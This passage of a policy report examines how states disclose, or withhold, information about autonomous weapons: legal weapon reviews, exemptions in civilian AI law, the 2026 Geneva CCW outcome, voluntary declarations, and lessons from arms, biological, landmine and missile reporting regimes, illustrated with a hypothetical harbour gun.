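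Like China, some states would exclude weapons that others would count. According to the United Nations, several suggested leaving out certain air and missile defences because they are defensive and their algorithms follow fixed rules. The harbour gun is defensive, but if its software learned from pictures to recognise crewed boats, the argument about fixed rules would not apply.

In 2022, Russia gave the Geneva group a paper on how its armed forces approach weapons that use AI. In it, Russia accepts that people remain responsible for such weapons, but says each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. The paper gives a foreign reader this principle but no way to tell which officer, if any, could stop a particular weapon.

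Israel publishes less policy of this kind, although Israeli companies sell some of the best-known autonomous weapons. Its diplomats have stressed the importance of human judgement, and its military has defended in general terms its use of targeting software in Gaza. Israel is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it.

None of these three governments has published a list of what it withholds about autonomous weapons, so a reader who finds no test results, for example, cannot tell whether they are secret or do not exist.

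### Who publishes legal reviews?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". It does not require the state to publish the answer. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but estimates usually put the number with a standing review procedure at about twenty or fewer. The number is uncertain because a state can review its weapons without telling anyone. Some states that are not parties, including the United States, also conduct reviews.

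Outsiders have asked for more openness since at least 2013, when Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, called for transparency in the legal reviews of robotic weapons (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

Britain, Australia, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States are among the states that have published their procedures for reviewing weapons. The British Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) shows how much a state can reveal about the process. Military lawyers review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing it, when the ministry commits to buying it, and when the weapon enters service. Two lawyers, who work outside the command chains of the army, navy and air force, sign each review.

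The British lawyers also review software that processes target data, and any change in how a system is used or what it can do. When troops need a weapon urgently, the lawyers may give their first advice orally and write it up later. If they decide a piece of equipment needs no review, they record that decision too.

The Ministry of Defence's page for the procedure showed no update in the decade after March 2016. The Lords committee had asked the government to show Parliament that the procedure worked for weapons that keep learning after deployment, and to set thresholds for a new review. Ministers replied that a new review "would be appropriate" after "material changes". If engineers retrain the harbour gun's software on a thousand new pictures of boats, the public cannot tell whether lawyers would review it again.

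Publishing results is much rarer. The Dutch ministry appears to be the only one that does so as a regular practice.

### Why the results stay secret

In its account of the British procedure, the Ministry of Defence says that reviews contain classified material about how weapons perform and how forces use them, so openness would "always be bounded" by national security. This reason applies to the harbour gun's error rates, but not to a lawyer's explanation of the rule against attacking civilians.

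The other main reason is that a review is legal advice, and governments, like private clients, claim the right to keep their lawyers' advice confidential. In *Ministry of Defence* (2022), the ICO, Britain's information regulator, considered a request for the legal advice behind a higher limit on the country's nuclear stockpile. The ministry cited national security and defence among its reasons for refusing. The regulator found that legal privilege was enough to cover everything the ministry had withheld.

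That case was about nuclear policy, but the same claim could cover a weapon review. If it did, removing every technical detail from the harbour gun's review would not be enough to get it released, because the remaining text would still be legal advice. A government can choose to waive this protection, and the Dutch opinions show that a defence ministry can publish legal advice about weapons and continue to seek it.

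Governments may also worry that a published review will help people who sue them. If lawyers approved a gun on condition that an operator watch it, and it sank a fishing boat while the operator was out of the room, the crew's families could use that condition as evidence. This would embarrass the government, but American classification rules, at least, do not accept such embarrassment as a reason for secrecy.

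### Would a published summary be enough?

As a compromise, states could publish a summary of each review without the technical detail. Britain has in effect tried this once, with a depleted uranium tank round called Charm-3. The round is not an autonomous weapon, but the case illustrates the uses and limits of a summary.

Nick Harvey, then the UK's armed forces minister, told members of Parliament that a ministry review had found depleted uranium weapons permissible under the Geneva Conventions. In 2011 he had to apologise because the review had never taken place, as both the campaign group Article 36 and Physics Today's *UK minister sorry for misleading Parliament over depleted uranium* (2011) recount. He then ordered one. *Call for increased transparency in UK weapons reviews* reports that Article 36 had joined other organisations and parliamentarians in asking him to conduct it openly.

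Weapons law had not required the missing review, because Charm-3 entered service before Britain joined the protocol. Harvey had told Parliament the same was true of more than 1,800 weapons and systems in the British inventory. A public list of reviews, giving only each weapon's name and a date, would have exposed the error at once.

Harvey (2012) announced the result the following July. He kept the review confidential as legal advice, but published the five legal questions it had considered, a short rationale for the answers, and its conclusion that British forces could use the round lawfully in an international armed conflict.

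Harvey supported some of his claims better than others. On health and the environment, he cited World Health Organisation studies and an International Atomic Energy Agency reference level for radiation, so a sceptical scientist could read the studies and challenge him. He spent only one sentence on whether troops could aim the round at military targets and spare civilians, attributing this to crew training, the weapon's design and automated targeting systems, and nobody outside the ministry could test that claim.

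The weakest part of the Charm-3 summary would matter most in a summary about an autonomous weapon. A similar sentence about the harbour gun might read, "Operator training, system design and target recognition mean that the gun is capable of being used discriminately." It would contain no secrets, but a fisherman could not learn from it whether the lawyers had seen any tests with crewed boats.

The conclusion would not help him much either, because a weapon that can be used lawfully somewhere may still be unlawful in a particular place. The harbour gun could easily pass review if the lawyers assumed a closed wartime port with no civilian boats, but be unlawful to use beside a busy marina. A useful summary therefore has to give the conditions under which the lawyers found the weapon lawful. British reviews may already record such limits.

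A summary for the harbour gun could contain:

- the date of the review and the software version it covered
- the legal rules the lawyers applied
- their conclusion, with the conditions that protect bystanders, such as the marked zone and a trained operator on duty
- the types of evidence they used, including whether it came from live trials or computer models
- the changes that would require a new review

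This would take little extra work in Britain, where reviewers already list their evidence in footnotes. Most of the information would be of no use to an attacker. Some conditions would be useful, such as a rule that the gun must not operate in fog, but the ministry could keep those in a classified annex and state publicly that further conditions exist.

Governments might publish summaries only when a review's findings are favourable. Harvey's statement was a special case, issued under public pressure, and it supported keeping the round. A rule would have to cover every review, including those that found a weapon unlawful or required changes to it. If a weapon's existence is secret, the ministry could include its review in a yearly total and publish the summary when it reveals the weapon.

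Summaries could also turn into standard paragraphs that lawyers copy from one weapon to the next. Requiring the date, version and conditions would reduce this risk but not remove it. The proposal is still a clear improvement on current practice in most countries, because a reader could compare the published conditions with what happened when the gun fired.

### Where civilian AI law stops

Some laws now require organisations to disclose how they use AI, but they mostly exclude weapons. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Whether a ministry or a private company uses them, these systems are exempt from the Act's requirements on documentation, human oversight and registration in an EU database.

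The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Suppose a company sells the harbour gun's recognition software to the navy, and also to a port authority that wants to monitor traffic. Only the navy's copy would be exempt. The duties that apply to the port authority's copy would depend on how risky its use is under the Act. The public might then be able to learn more about the software's use in monitoring traffic than about its use in selecting boats to shoot.

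EU legislators justified the AI Act's military exemption partly by arguing that public international law is a more appropriate framework for AI in weapons. This is a fair argument about regulating the use of force but a weak one about disclosure, because the main international legal duty to examine new weapons, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, does not require states to publish anything.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, Israel, the United States and the EU were among the first to sign. The convention requires transparency and oversight for AI that could affect human rights, but it does not cover national defence. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law.

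National registers of algorithms have similar gaps. The Dutch government's public register allows exceptions for defence and intelligence. Britain's standard for recording government algorithms lets departments withhold information on grounds modelled on freedom of information law, which has exemptions for defence and national security. US federal agencies leave national security systems out of the AI inventories they publish.

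Nothing in these exemptions stops a defence ministry from publishing information. The navy could fill in a register's standard form for the harbour gun, giving its purpose, the office responsible and a contact for complaints, and mark the technical fields as withheld. A form designed for welfare or parking software would omit some essentials, such as the zone and what happens when the operator's link fails, but readers would see which questions the navy had declined to answer.

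### Policy and particular weapons compared

| Country | What it publishes as policy | What it publishes about particular weapons | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI rules with approval levels, safeguards and duties; legal review procedure | A summary of one legal review, of a tank round that is not autonomous | Expressly: a list of compliant systems, and legal advice |
| Australia | Legal review procedure; stages of control from design to use | No regular publication of reviews | The reviews |
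| Netherlands | Standing review commission; a definition from 2017 | Legal opinions, redacted where necessary | Expressly: redacted passages |
| Sweden | Standing review body and the ordinance that governs it | No regular publication of findings | Most findings |
| Japan | Risk categories and checks for equipment that uses AI | No regular publication of project decisions | Project files |
| China | Five features of "unacceptable" weapons; general conditions for acceptable ones | No known reviews | No published list |
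| Russia | General principles on responsibility and human control | No known reviews | No published list |
| Israel | General statements about human judgement | No known reviews | No published list |

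## What have states agreed to tell one another?

No government has made a binding promise to tell the others which autonomous weapons it has or who oversees them. States have accepted only a few voluntary texts, and the most detailed comes from Geneva.

### How the Geneva talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a framework with five protocols so far, each about one kind of weapon. A sixth, on autonomous weapons, would bind only the states that joined it. The convention's 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

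Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first decision to discuss these weapons to 2013. In 2023 the parties told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This wording let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same draft as those that opposed one. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, while its chair, In den Bosch, revised a rolling text. The group's report is not binding. It goes to a Review Conference, held about every five years, where the parties decide what happens next.

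Campaign groups and the Red Cross can attend and submit papers, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, posts the drafts online. But delegates settle much of the hardest wording informally. On 3 September 2026, In den Bosch moved the paragraphs on human judgement and control to an informal meeting that evening, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the text was still not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement two days later. Outsiders can compare successive drafts but may not learn which government asked for a deletion.

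### The clauses on sharing information

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems covers information sharing between states in half a sentence of its paragraph on legal reviews: "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States is encouraged". Under the draft, states should bear in mind national security and commercial limits on proprietary information.

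This commits states to very little. "Practices" means how a government conducts its reviews, so governments need not share what any review found. They share this information with one another, not with the public. Each government also decides for itself when security or commercial interests justify withholding information. Unlike the American classification order and the Tshwane Principles, the Geneva draft contains no test of whether disclosure would do harm.

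The navy that owns the harbour gun could follow the clause by telling a friendly government that two lawyers examine every new weapon, without mentioning the gun. It could also tell nobody anything without breaching the clause, which only encourages states to share information.

Officials already exchange information about legal reviews of autonomous weapons. Australia has convened expert meetings on these reviews since 2023, and government experts described their national practices to each other in Geneva in March 2025. Such meetings can help a ministry set up its own review procedure, but they do not show whether a particular weapon has passed a review.

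The draft is firmer about incidents. States "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of the laws of war. Because these mechanisms need only be internal, a port commander's report to the ministry would be enough, even if the ministry then kept it secret.

The clause also covers fewer incidents than it may seem to. If the harbour gun sank a fishing boat in peacetime, the clause might not apply, because most of the laws of war apply only during armed conflict. It also would not normally cover a near miss in which the operator stopped the gun with a second to spare, although engineers could learn a lot from it.

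The draft's other provisions on information concern a state's own personnel. Operators should have displays they can understand, and commanders should know what the weapon can and cannot do. The draft provides for no declaration, register of weapons or publication. It names no body to receive reports and gives states no procedure for questioning each other about them.

### What changed by September 2026

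The final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, does not appear to have added any of this. According to the United Nations transcript, the topics In den Bosch listed when he presented it to the parties were the characterisation of the weapons, the laws of war, human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility and accountability. He did not mention any duty to inform outsiders.

Some late changes nevertheless affect what a state could be asked to disclose. The December draft included a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that states could not use lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Reporting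 duties usually follow from other duties, so a state that has made no commitment about its stockpiles has little to report about them.

On the same day, In den Bosch shortened another paragraph, apparently the one on incidents, to "the essence that is needed, without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Some delegations had considered even a duty to report within their own governments intrusive.

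During 2026 the draft also gained provisions to make the weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text omits all four, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. Traceability matters most for disclosure, because investigators can use a traceable weapon's records to reconstruct what it did. If the harbour gun kept no records, the navy could publish the date of a firing but could not honestly explain why the gun had fired.

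The final report also drops references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. Much of the human oversight of the harbour gun took place at those stages. The report still includes legal reviews, so it does not leave out the earlier stages entirely.

Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate stated that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on record. A declaration could still cover many other subjects.

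The new characterisation makes it harder to decide what such a declaration should cover. The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technology. The final wording is "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, argues that this could include much looser networks, whose membership may change from one attack to the next. If the harbour gun sometimes takes data from the port authority's traffic radar, a declaration about the gun alone might leave out part of the weapon. In den Bosch maintained that the two phrases mean the same. The navy could avoid the problem by stating that the gun also uses data from outside sources, without naming them.

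### The decision of 21 November 2026

The Review Conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. It will decide only then whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. The article appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which meant that delegates had not agreed on them. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text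 still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. It has also long held that each state should choose its own form of human control. A state could hold that view and still tell others which form it had chosen, but Russia has not offered to do so.

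Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, and a year later Human Rights Watch counted 76. During the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots used a looser measure and counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The UN General Assembly had called on the parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Under the consensus rule, a refusal by Russia or the United States could still block agreement.

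The International Committee of the Red Cross, a guardian of the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". The outcome gives states until 2028 to write a reporting clause if they want one. But the same consensus rule applies to that clause, so the most secretive government taking part can veto it.

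### What would a treaty add?

Supporters of a treaty mostly ask for limits on the weapons. The ICRC (2026) wants to keep the existing elements and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule that autonomous weapons may target only objects that are military by nature. Neither addition would require a state to publish anything.

Making the existing draft binding might not get states to share much more either. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) recommended making the requirements in the draft's part on legal reviews legally binding, so that states would have to conduct the reviews. But if the sentence on exchanging practices kept the words "voluntary" and "encouraged", a state that shared nothing would still comply.

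Some governments have drafted treaties of their own. A mostly Latin American group submitted a draft sixth protocol in 2023, and Pakistan put forward a separate proposal. No state has joined either, so any article on transparency in them is still only a suggestion. To be useful, such an article would have to specify what states publish and how much they may hold back. An invented one might read:

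> Each year, each party shall publish the classes of autonomous weapon it has in service. For each class, it shall state the types of target, the limits on area and time, whether an operator can stop the weapon, and which post-holder authorises its use. A party may withhold operational detail if it states what kind of detail it is withholding.

The harbour navy could comply without revealing anything its model declaration keeps secret. The article would not require a government to adopt any particular form of human control, so it might be easier to accept than a ban. But the United States and Britain would both have to disclose more than they do now to fill in the first line.

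States that want such an article could also adopt it among themselves without Russia's consent, but they would probably be the states that already publish the most. Governments have accepted regular reporting under older arms treaties, though those treaties cover weapons that are easier to define and count.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Outside the Geneva talks, the United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023 and revised it that November. Britain, Japan and Israel have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

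States that endorse the declaration promise to make their commitment public and to release "appropriate information" about how they carry it out. The Geneva draft contains no such promise. But the declaration does not define "appropriate", set a deadline or provide a reporting form, and nobody checks whether a state has released anything. Britain could say that its published AI rules fulfil the promise, and a government that had only announced its endorsement might also claim to have kept it.

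The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, produced a call to action that the United States and China endorsed. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that encourages states to exchange good practice and build confidence.

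The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, came closest to asking for declarations. Its document encourages states to share information about their national oversight arrangements where national security allows. This is the right kind of information, since it concerns who supervises military AI rather than how the AI performs. But only 35 of the 85 states attending endorsed the document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The more specific wording may not be the only reason, because the American government had also changed since Seoul.

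| Text | Who accepted it | What states should share or publish | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements | The group, by consensus, in September 2026 | In the December 2025 draft, practices on legal review, between states and voluntarily | No |
| Political Declaration | 58 states by November 2024 | Their endorsement and "appropriate information" on carrying it out | No |
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 states, including the United States and China | Nothing specific about weapons | No |
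| Seoul, 2024 | 61 states, without China | Good practice, between states | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 states, without the United States or China | National oversight arrangements, where security allows | No |

One advantage of the Political Declaration and the REAIM documents over the Geneva text is that they cover military AI in general, including software that recommends targets to a person, such as the systems Israel used in Gaza. That software falls outside the Geneva talks as long as people decide whether to attack. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI (2025) recommended that states consider whether this software needs its own international process.

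### Promises about nuclear weapons

The best-known international statements about human oversight concern nuclear weapons. In a joint paper to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia did not join either statement.

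These declarations of oversight reveal no operational details, such as warning systems, launch codes or the time a president has to decide. An enemy already assumed that people make the launch decision, so the governments gave up almost nothing by declaring it.

It is much harder to say what these governments gained. The three Western governments described their promise as long-standing policy, so by their own account it changed nothing in practice. Neither statement provided for inspections or a way to ask questions. If one of these governments later handed part of the process to software, the others would probably have to learn of it through intelligence.

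The statements had some effect on diplomacy. The American wording reappeared in the first version of the Political Declaration, though not in the revised one, and the states at Seoul included it in their blueprint. At the meeting in Peru, China and the United States also publicly affirmed the same principle, at a time when they agreed on little else about military AI. A government that abandoned the principle would now be breaking a public promise, which may make its officials hesitate.

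The 2022 promise covers the information that leaders receive as well as their decision, while the 2024 promise covers only the decision. This difference matters for any declaration. If a system gave a president four minutes to act on a software warning that nobody else had checked, the president would still control the decision. The system would therefore satisfy the 2024 promise, but it would be much harder to reconcile with the 2022 one.

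A navy could similarly promise that a human controls the decision to use its harbour gun. This would be true even if no operator were watching, because the port commander authorises each activation.

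## How has public reporting worked for other weapons?

Governments have reported for decades on tanks, biological research, landmines and missiles without revealing how they would fight. The reports have worked best where outsiders could count or observe the same things themselves.

### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991. Every year the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asks each government how many major weapons it exported and imported in the previous calendar year. The register covers seven categories of these weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles, and governments can also report small arms. Reporting is voluntary, and anyone can read the reports in an online database.

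A return gives the number of weapons traded and the trading partners, but not how well the weapons perform. Because buyers and sellers both report, readers can check one government's figures against the other's. For example, one government might report selling 20 tanks to a country that reports buying 12. The mismatch may be innocent if the two governments counted the same delivery in different years.

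In the early 2000s, more than 100 governments usually reported each year. UNODA (2026) counted 71 in 2024 and 75 in 2025. Its yearbook had earlier listed only 65 for 2024, and late reports may explain the difference. In the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in armaments* (2022), member states expressed concern at the low number of reports.

The Register's coverage is better than it looks from the number of returns. UNODA estimates that it captures around 90 per cent of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. A missing report from one large exporter leaves a much bigger gap than missing reports from thirty small importers.

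Many returns are empty because the government traded nothing. It can file a "nil" report so that readers know it did not ignore the request. If it does not intend to trade for the next three years, it can file a rolling nil report that covers that period. If its plans change and nobody corrects the form, a report that was honest when filed becomes false.

The largest gap is in weapons that states make for themselves. The General Assembly asks states for data on exports and imports, but data on national production and existing stocks is optional. If the harbour navy had its gun built at home, it could leave the gun out and still file a complete return. An imported gun might not appear either, because the artillery category starts at a calibre of 75 millimetres, and a 40-millimetre gun would probably fall outside all seven categories.

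### How the Register took in armed drones

American forces began firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in 2001. Governments could already have reported armed drones to the Register, because its definition of a combat aircraft did not require a pilot on board. But the category did not mention them until 2016, when experts updating the definitions for the United Nations added unmanned combat aircraft. Armed drones with rotors, which belong with attack helicopters, were added later. UNODA (2022) reported that a group of experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China, had recommended adding them, and the General Assembly endorsed this in December 2022, about 21 years after the first strikes.

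The delay is partly procedural. A new group of experts reviews the Register about every three years and needs consensus to recommend a change, which then goes to the General Assembly. Experts had also discussed small arms since 2000, but in 2016 they recommended only a trial, and states still report small arms alongside the seven categories rather than as an eighth.

The 2022 experts considered whether new technology had made the categories outdated, as their chair told the UN General Assembly (2022), but they mainly recommended changes to the type of aircraft and the description of small arms. Another review followed in 2025, and that December the General Assembly decided to adapt the Register to the review's recommendations. UNODA's request for data in February 2026 still refers to seven main categories, and none of the headings UNODA publishes mentions autonomy. A drone that a pilot flies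 by remote control and a drone that selects its own targets can therefore appear in the same row.

Adding autonomy to the Register would meet political resistance as well as technical difficulty. Russia told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in 2025 that it was sceptical about widening the Register's scope, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Russia also complained that others had used the Register for purposes outside its scope, including working out the terms of arms embargoes. A government that fears such uses has a reason to report less, even if the information would not help an enemy in battle.

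### Yearly declarations on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons (United Nations, 2025). It has no inspection body. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, which they expanded in 1991. A government's declaration covers its high-security laboratories, its research on defence against biological attack, unusual outbreaks of disease, its vaccine factories and any past weapons programme. The convention does not require these declarations, but the parties treat them as a political commitment.

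All parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) can read a declaration, but the public can read it only if the government that filed it agrees. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's official online list, *CBM Report Submissions*, names every state that has filed, so anyone can see that a government has filed even when its declaration is not public.

More states have been submitting declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events (2025) counted 106 in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, when about three in five parties took part. States had submitted another 101 by mid-August 2025. CBW Events suggests that some governments may hold back because nobody has made clear what the declarations achieve. Shearer, Potter and colleagues found in *BWC confidence building measures* that doubts about accuracy and completeness, restricted access and a lack of analysis had limited the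 declarations' value.

The Soviet Union submitted the most serious false declarations. It took part in the exchange from 1987 while running a large secret biological weapons programme. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Other governments could not check the Soviet declarations by inspecting laboratories, because the exchange involved only written forms.

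### Landmine reports

Article 7 of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty requires each state to file a first report within 180 days of becoming bound by the treaty and an update every year. The state must report how many antipersonnel mines it holds and of what types, where mined areas are, how far destruction has progressed, and how many mines it is keeping for training. It must also give the technical features of each type it has made or owned, to help people who clear mines recognise them. The United Nations publishes the reports.

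States can disclose this much partly because they have given up the weapon. Clearance teams now save lives using details that would once have helped an enemy clear a minefield. The harbour navy wants to keep using its gun, so the same reasoning would not make it safe to publish the gun's sensor performance.

Public figures on landmines can be quite exact. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), Bangladesh and Finland each kept more than 12,000 mines, and Angola disposed of its last 511 in 2024. But only about half of the parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have filed a yearly report in recent years, a clear fall from the early 2000s. Some of the missing reports would contain little news, since the United Nations (2025) listed only 114 of the treaty's 166 parties in 2025 as still having obligations to fulfil.

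Mines also leave evidence that can contradict a report. Yemen reported in 2002 that it had destroyed its stockpile, but government troops laid mines near the capital in 2011. The mines injured civilians, and the government admitted a violation two years later. The 2002 report may have been wrong, or the troops may have used mines kept for training or acquired later. Either way, the mines in the ground showed that the public account was incomplete. The treaty's parties now also have a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, whose task, according to its *Preliminary Observations* (2025), is to consider whether concerns about banned activities are credible.

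A state has a legal duty to report only while it remains in the mine ban treaty. In March 2025 five NATO countries (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) announced that they would leave because of the threat from Russia. Arab News' *Landmine casualties swell amid ban challenges* adds that Ukraine has tried to suspend its compliance, which campaigners say the treaty does not permit. A withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, so the five no longer have to report. Finland, for example, can now acquire more mines without having to tell the public how many it has.

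### Notices of missile launches

The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, aims to limit the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Subscribing states make a political promise to send each other a yearly declaration on their missile policy and to give notice before launching a ballistic missile or space rocket. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the declaration includes the number and general class of missiles launched. States upload the declarations and launch notices to a platform that Austria manages, which other subscribers can read without the documents being made public.

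In the code's early years, most states sent no declaration. In 2004 the subscribers introduced a short form for those with nothing to report. The share of states sending declarations rose from about a third in 2005 to more than two-thirds a few years later, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2022), which supports the code. Much of the increase came from states without missiles, which had little to report. But the consortium judges that states with missiles or space rockets now comply well. Some have done more than file declarations. Norway, for example, opened its Andøya launch site to visitors from other states in 2004.

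Launch notices reveal more about military activity. Maitre and Meyzonnade, in *The HCoC at Twenty*, found that they had become general practice for long-range missile tests and satellite launches, although the concrete effect of the Hague Code of Conduct was hard to assess. Subscribers give up little secrecy by announcing a long-range launch, because hiding one would mean evading other countries' satellites and radar.

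States can disagree about how much notice of a missile test is enough. In July 2026, China, which does not subscribe to the code, fired a missile over the Pacific from a submarine. It warned several countries and temporarily restricted the sea and airspace around the test area. American officials complained that the warning came only a few hours before the launch and contained too few details, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they had received notice but were still concerned about the test.

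In August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, including the general class of missile, the launch area, the planned direction and the launch window. They argued that giving this notice does not constrain military operations. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said that the code did not bind China. Even a subscriber that gave the same few hours' warning would not have missed a deadline, because the code only encourages subscribers to give notice as early as possible.

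### What makes reporting work?

| System | What states report | Legal duty? | Who can read it | How many take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | Major weapons exported and imported | No | Everyone | 75 states in 2025, down from over 100 in the early 2000s |
| Biological declarations | Laboratories, defence research, outbreaks and vaccine factories | No, a political commitment | Other parties, and the public if the state agrees | 113 states in 2024, a record |
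| Landmine reports | Mines held, destroyed and kept, and mined areas | Yes | Everyone | About half of parties in recent years, fewer than in the early 2000s |
| Missile code | Missile policy, past launches and notice of new ones | No, a political commitment | Other subscribers | Over two-thirds send declarations, up from a third in 2005 |

A legal duty to report raises participation less than one might expect. The Arms Trade Treaty allows a fairly direct comparison with the Register, because its parties must report on much the same exports and imports. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) shows that by late August 2026, 70 of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 had filed one (61 per cent). At the same stage in 2016, 72 per cent had filed for 2015. The 2015 figure is now 87 per cent, but it includes late reports, so comparing it with the 2025 figure would overstate the decline.

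The treaty's 70 reports are slightly fewer than the 75 the voluntary Register received in 2025. The treaty's reporting rate among its parties is much higher than the Register's, but those states chose to accept the duty to report. A reporting treaty on autonomous weapons would have the same selection bias. The duty would still be useful, because other parties could treat a failure to report as a breach.

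States can also comply with the Arms Trade Treaty without informing the public. The treaty lets them leave out commercially sensitive and national security information, and they can keep a whole report from the public. They withheld 8 per cent of reports for 2015 and 30 per cent of those for 2025. Of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025, about 49 made one public. ATT Monitor, a civil society project, judged that only 23 per cent of parties had filed a report detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent.

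Organisers can raise participation by making empty reports easy to file, as the missile code did. A state with no autonomous weapons in service could declare this on a short form. But even with high participation, the public would learn little if most reports came from such states. A hundred empty reports, with none from the United States, China or Russia, would be much less informative than the Register's 75 reports.

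Counts are easier to check than descriptions when people outside the state can observe what it counts. Suppose the harbour navy reports that in one year the port commander switched the gun on 212 times, the gun fired on nine occasions, and operators stopped it on three others. People in the port would have heard the firings and seen the warning light. They could dispute a report of only two firings, but they probably could not confirm the three stops.

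Those three stops could mean that operators are alert or that the software keeps choosing the wrong boats. A useful report would therefore list what the software selected each time, even if it left out the feature that caused the mistake. Reports of landmines in a warehouse need much less interpretation.

Sharing information only among governments may persuade them to disclose more, but it leaves out people who could be hurt. When a state launches a missile, it can inform both groups. It gives other governments the class of missile and the direction of flight, and it warns pilots and ships to stay out of an area. The navy could likewise brief neighbouring governments on the harbour gun's oversight and use the buoys and red light to warn fishermen. Voters would still need a public declaration of who is responsible for the gun.

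### Where the comparison breaks down

A clearance team can dig up a mine, and satellites can detect a missile launch, but autonomy depends largely on software, which nobody can see from outside.

A register that counts transfers can miss a weapon that becomes autonomous after delivery. Suppose a navy imports six semi-autonomous guns, which fire only on boats an operator has selected, and the Register has a category for them. Buyer and seller each report six guns. Two years later, the navy's engineers install software that selects the boats itself. No more guns have crossed a border and the navy still has six, so both returns remain accurate even though the guns are now autonomous.

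Frequent software updates make this problem worse. The Register took 21 years to cover armed drones with rotors, which are at least easy to tell from crewed helicopters. Engineers might update a weapon's software a dozen times between expert reviews held every three years. A yearly report would therefore need to name the software version it described, and someone would still have to check that the weapon was running that version.

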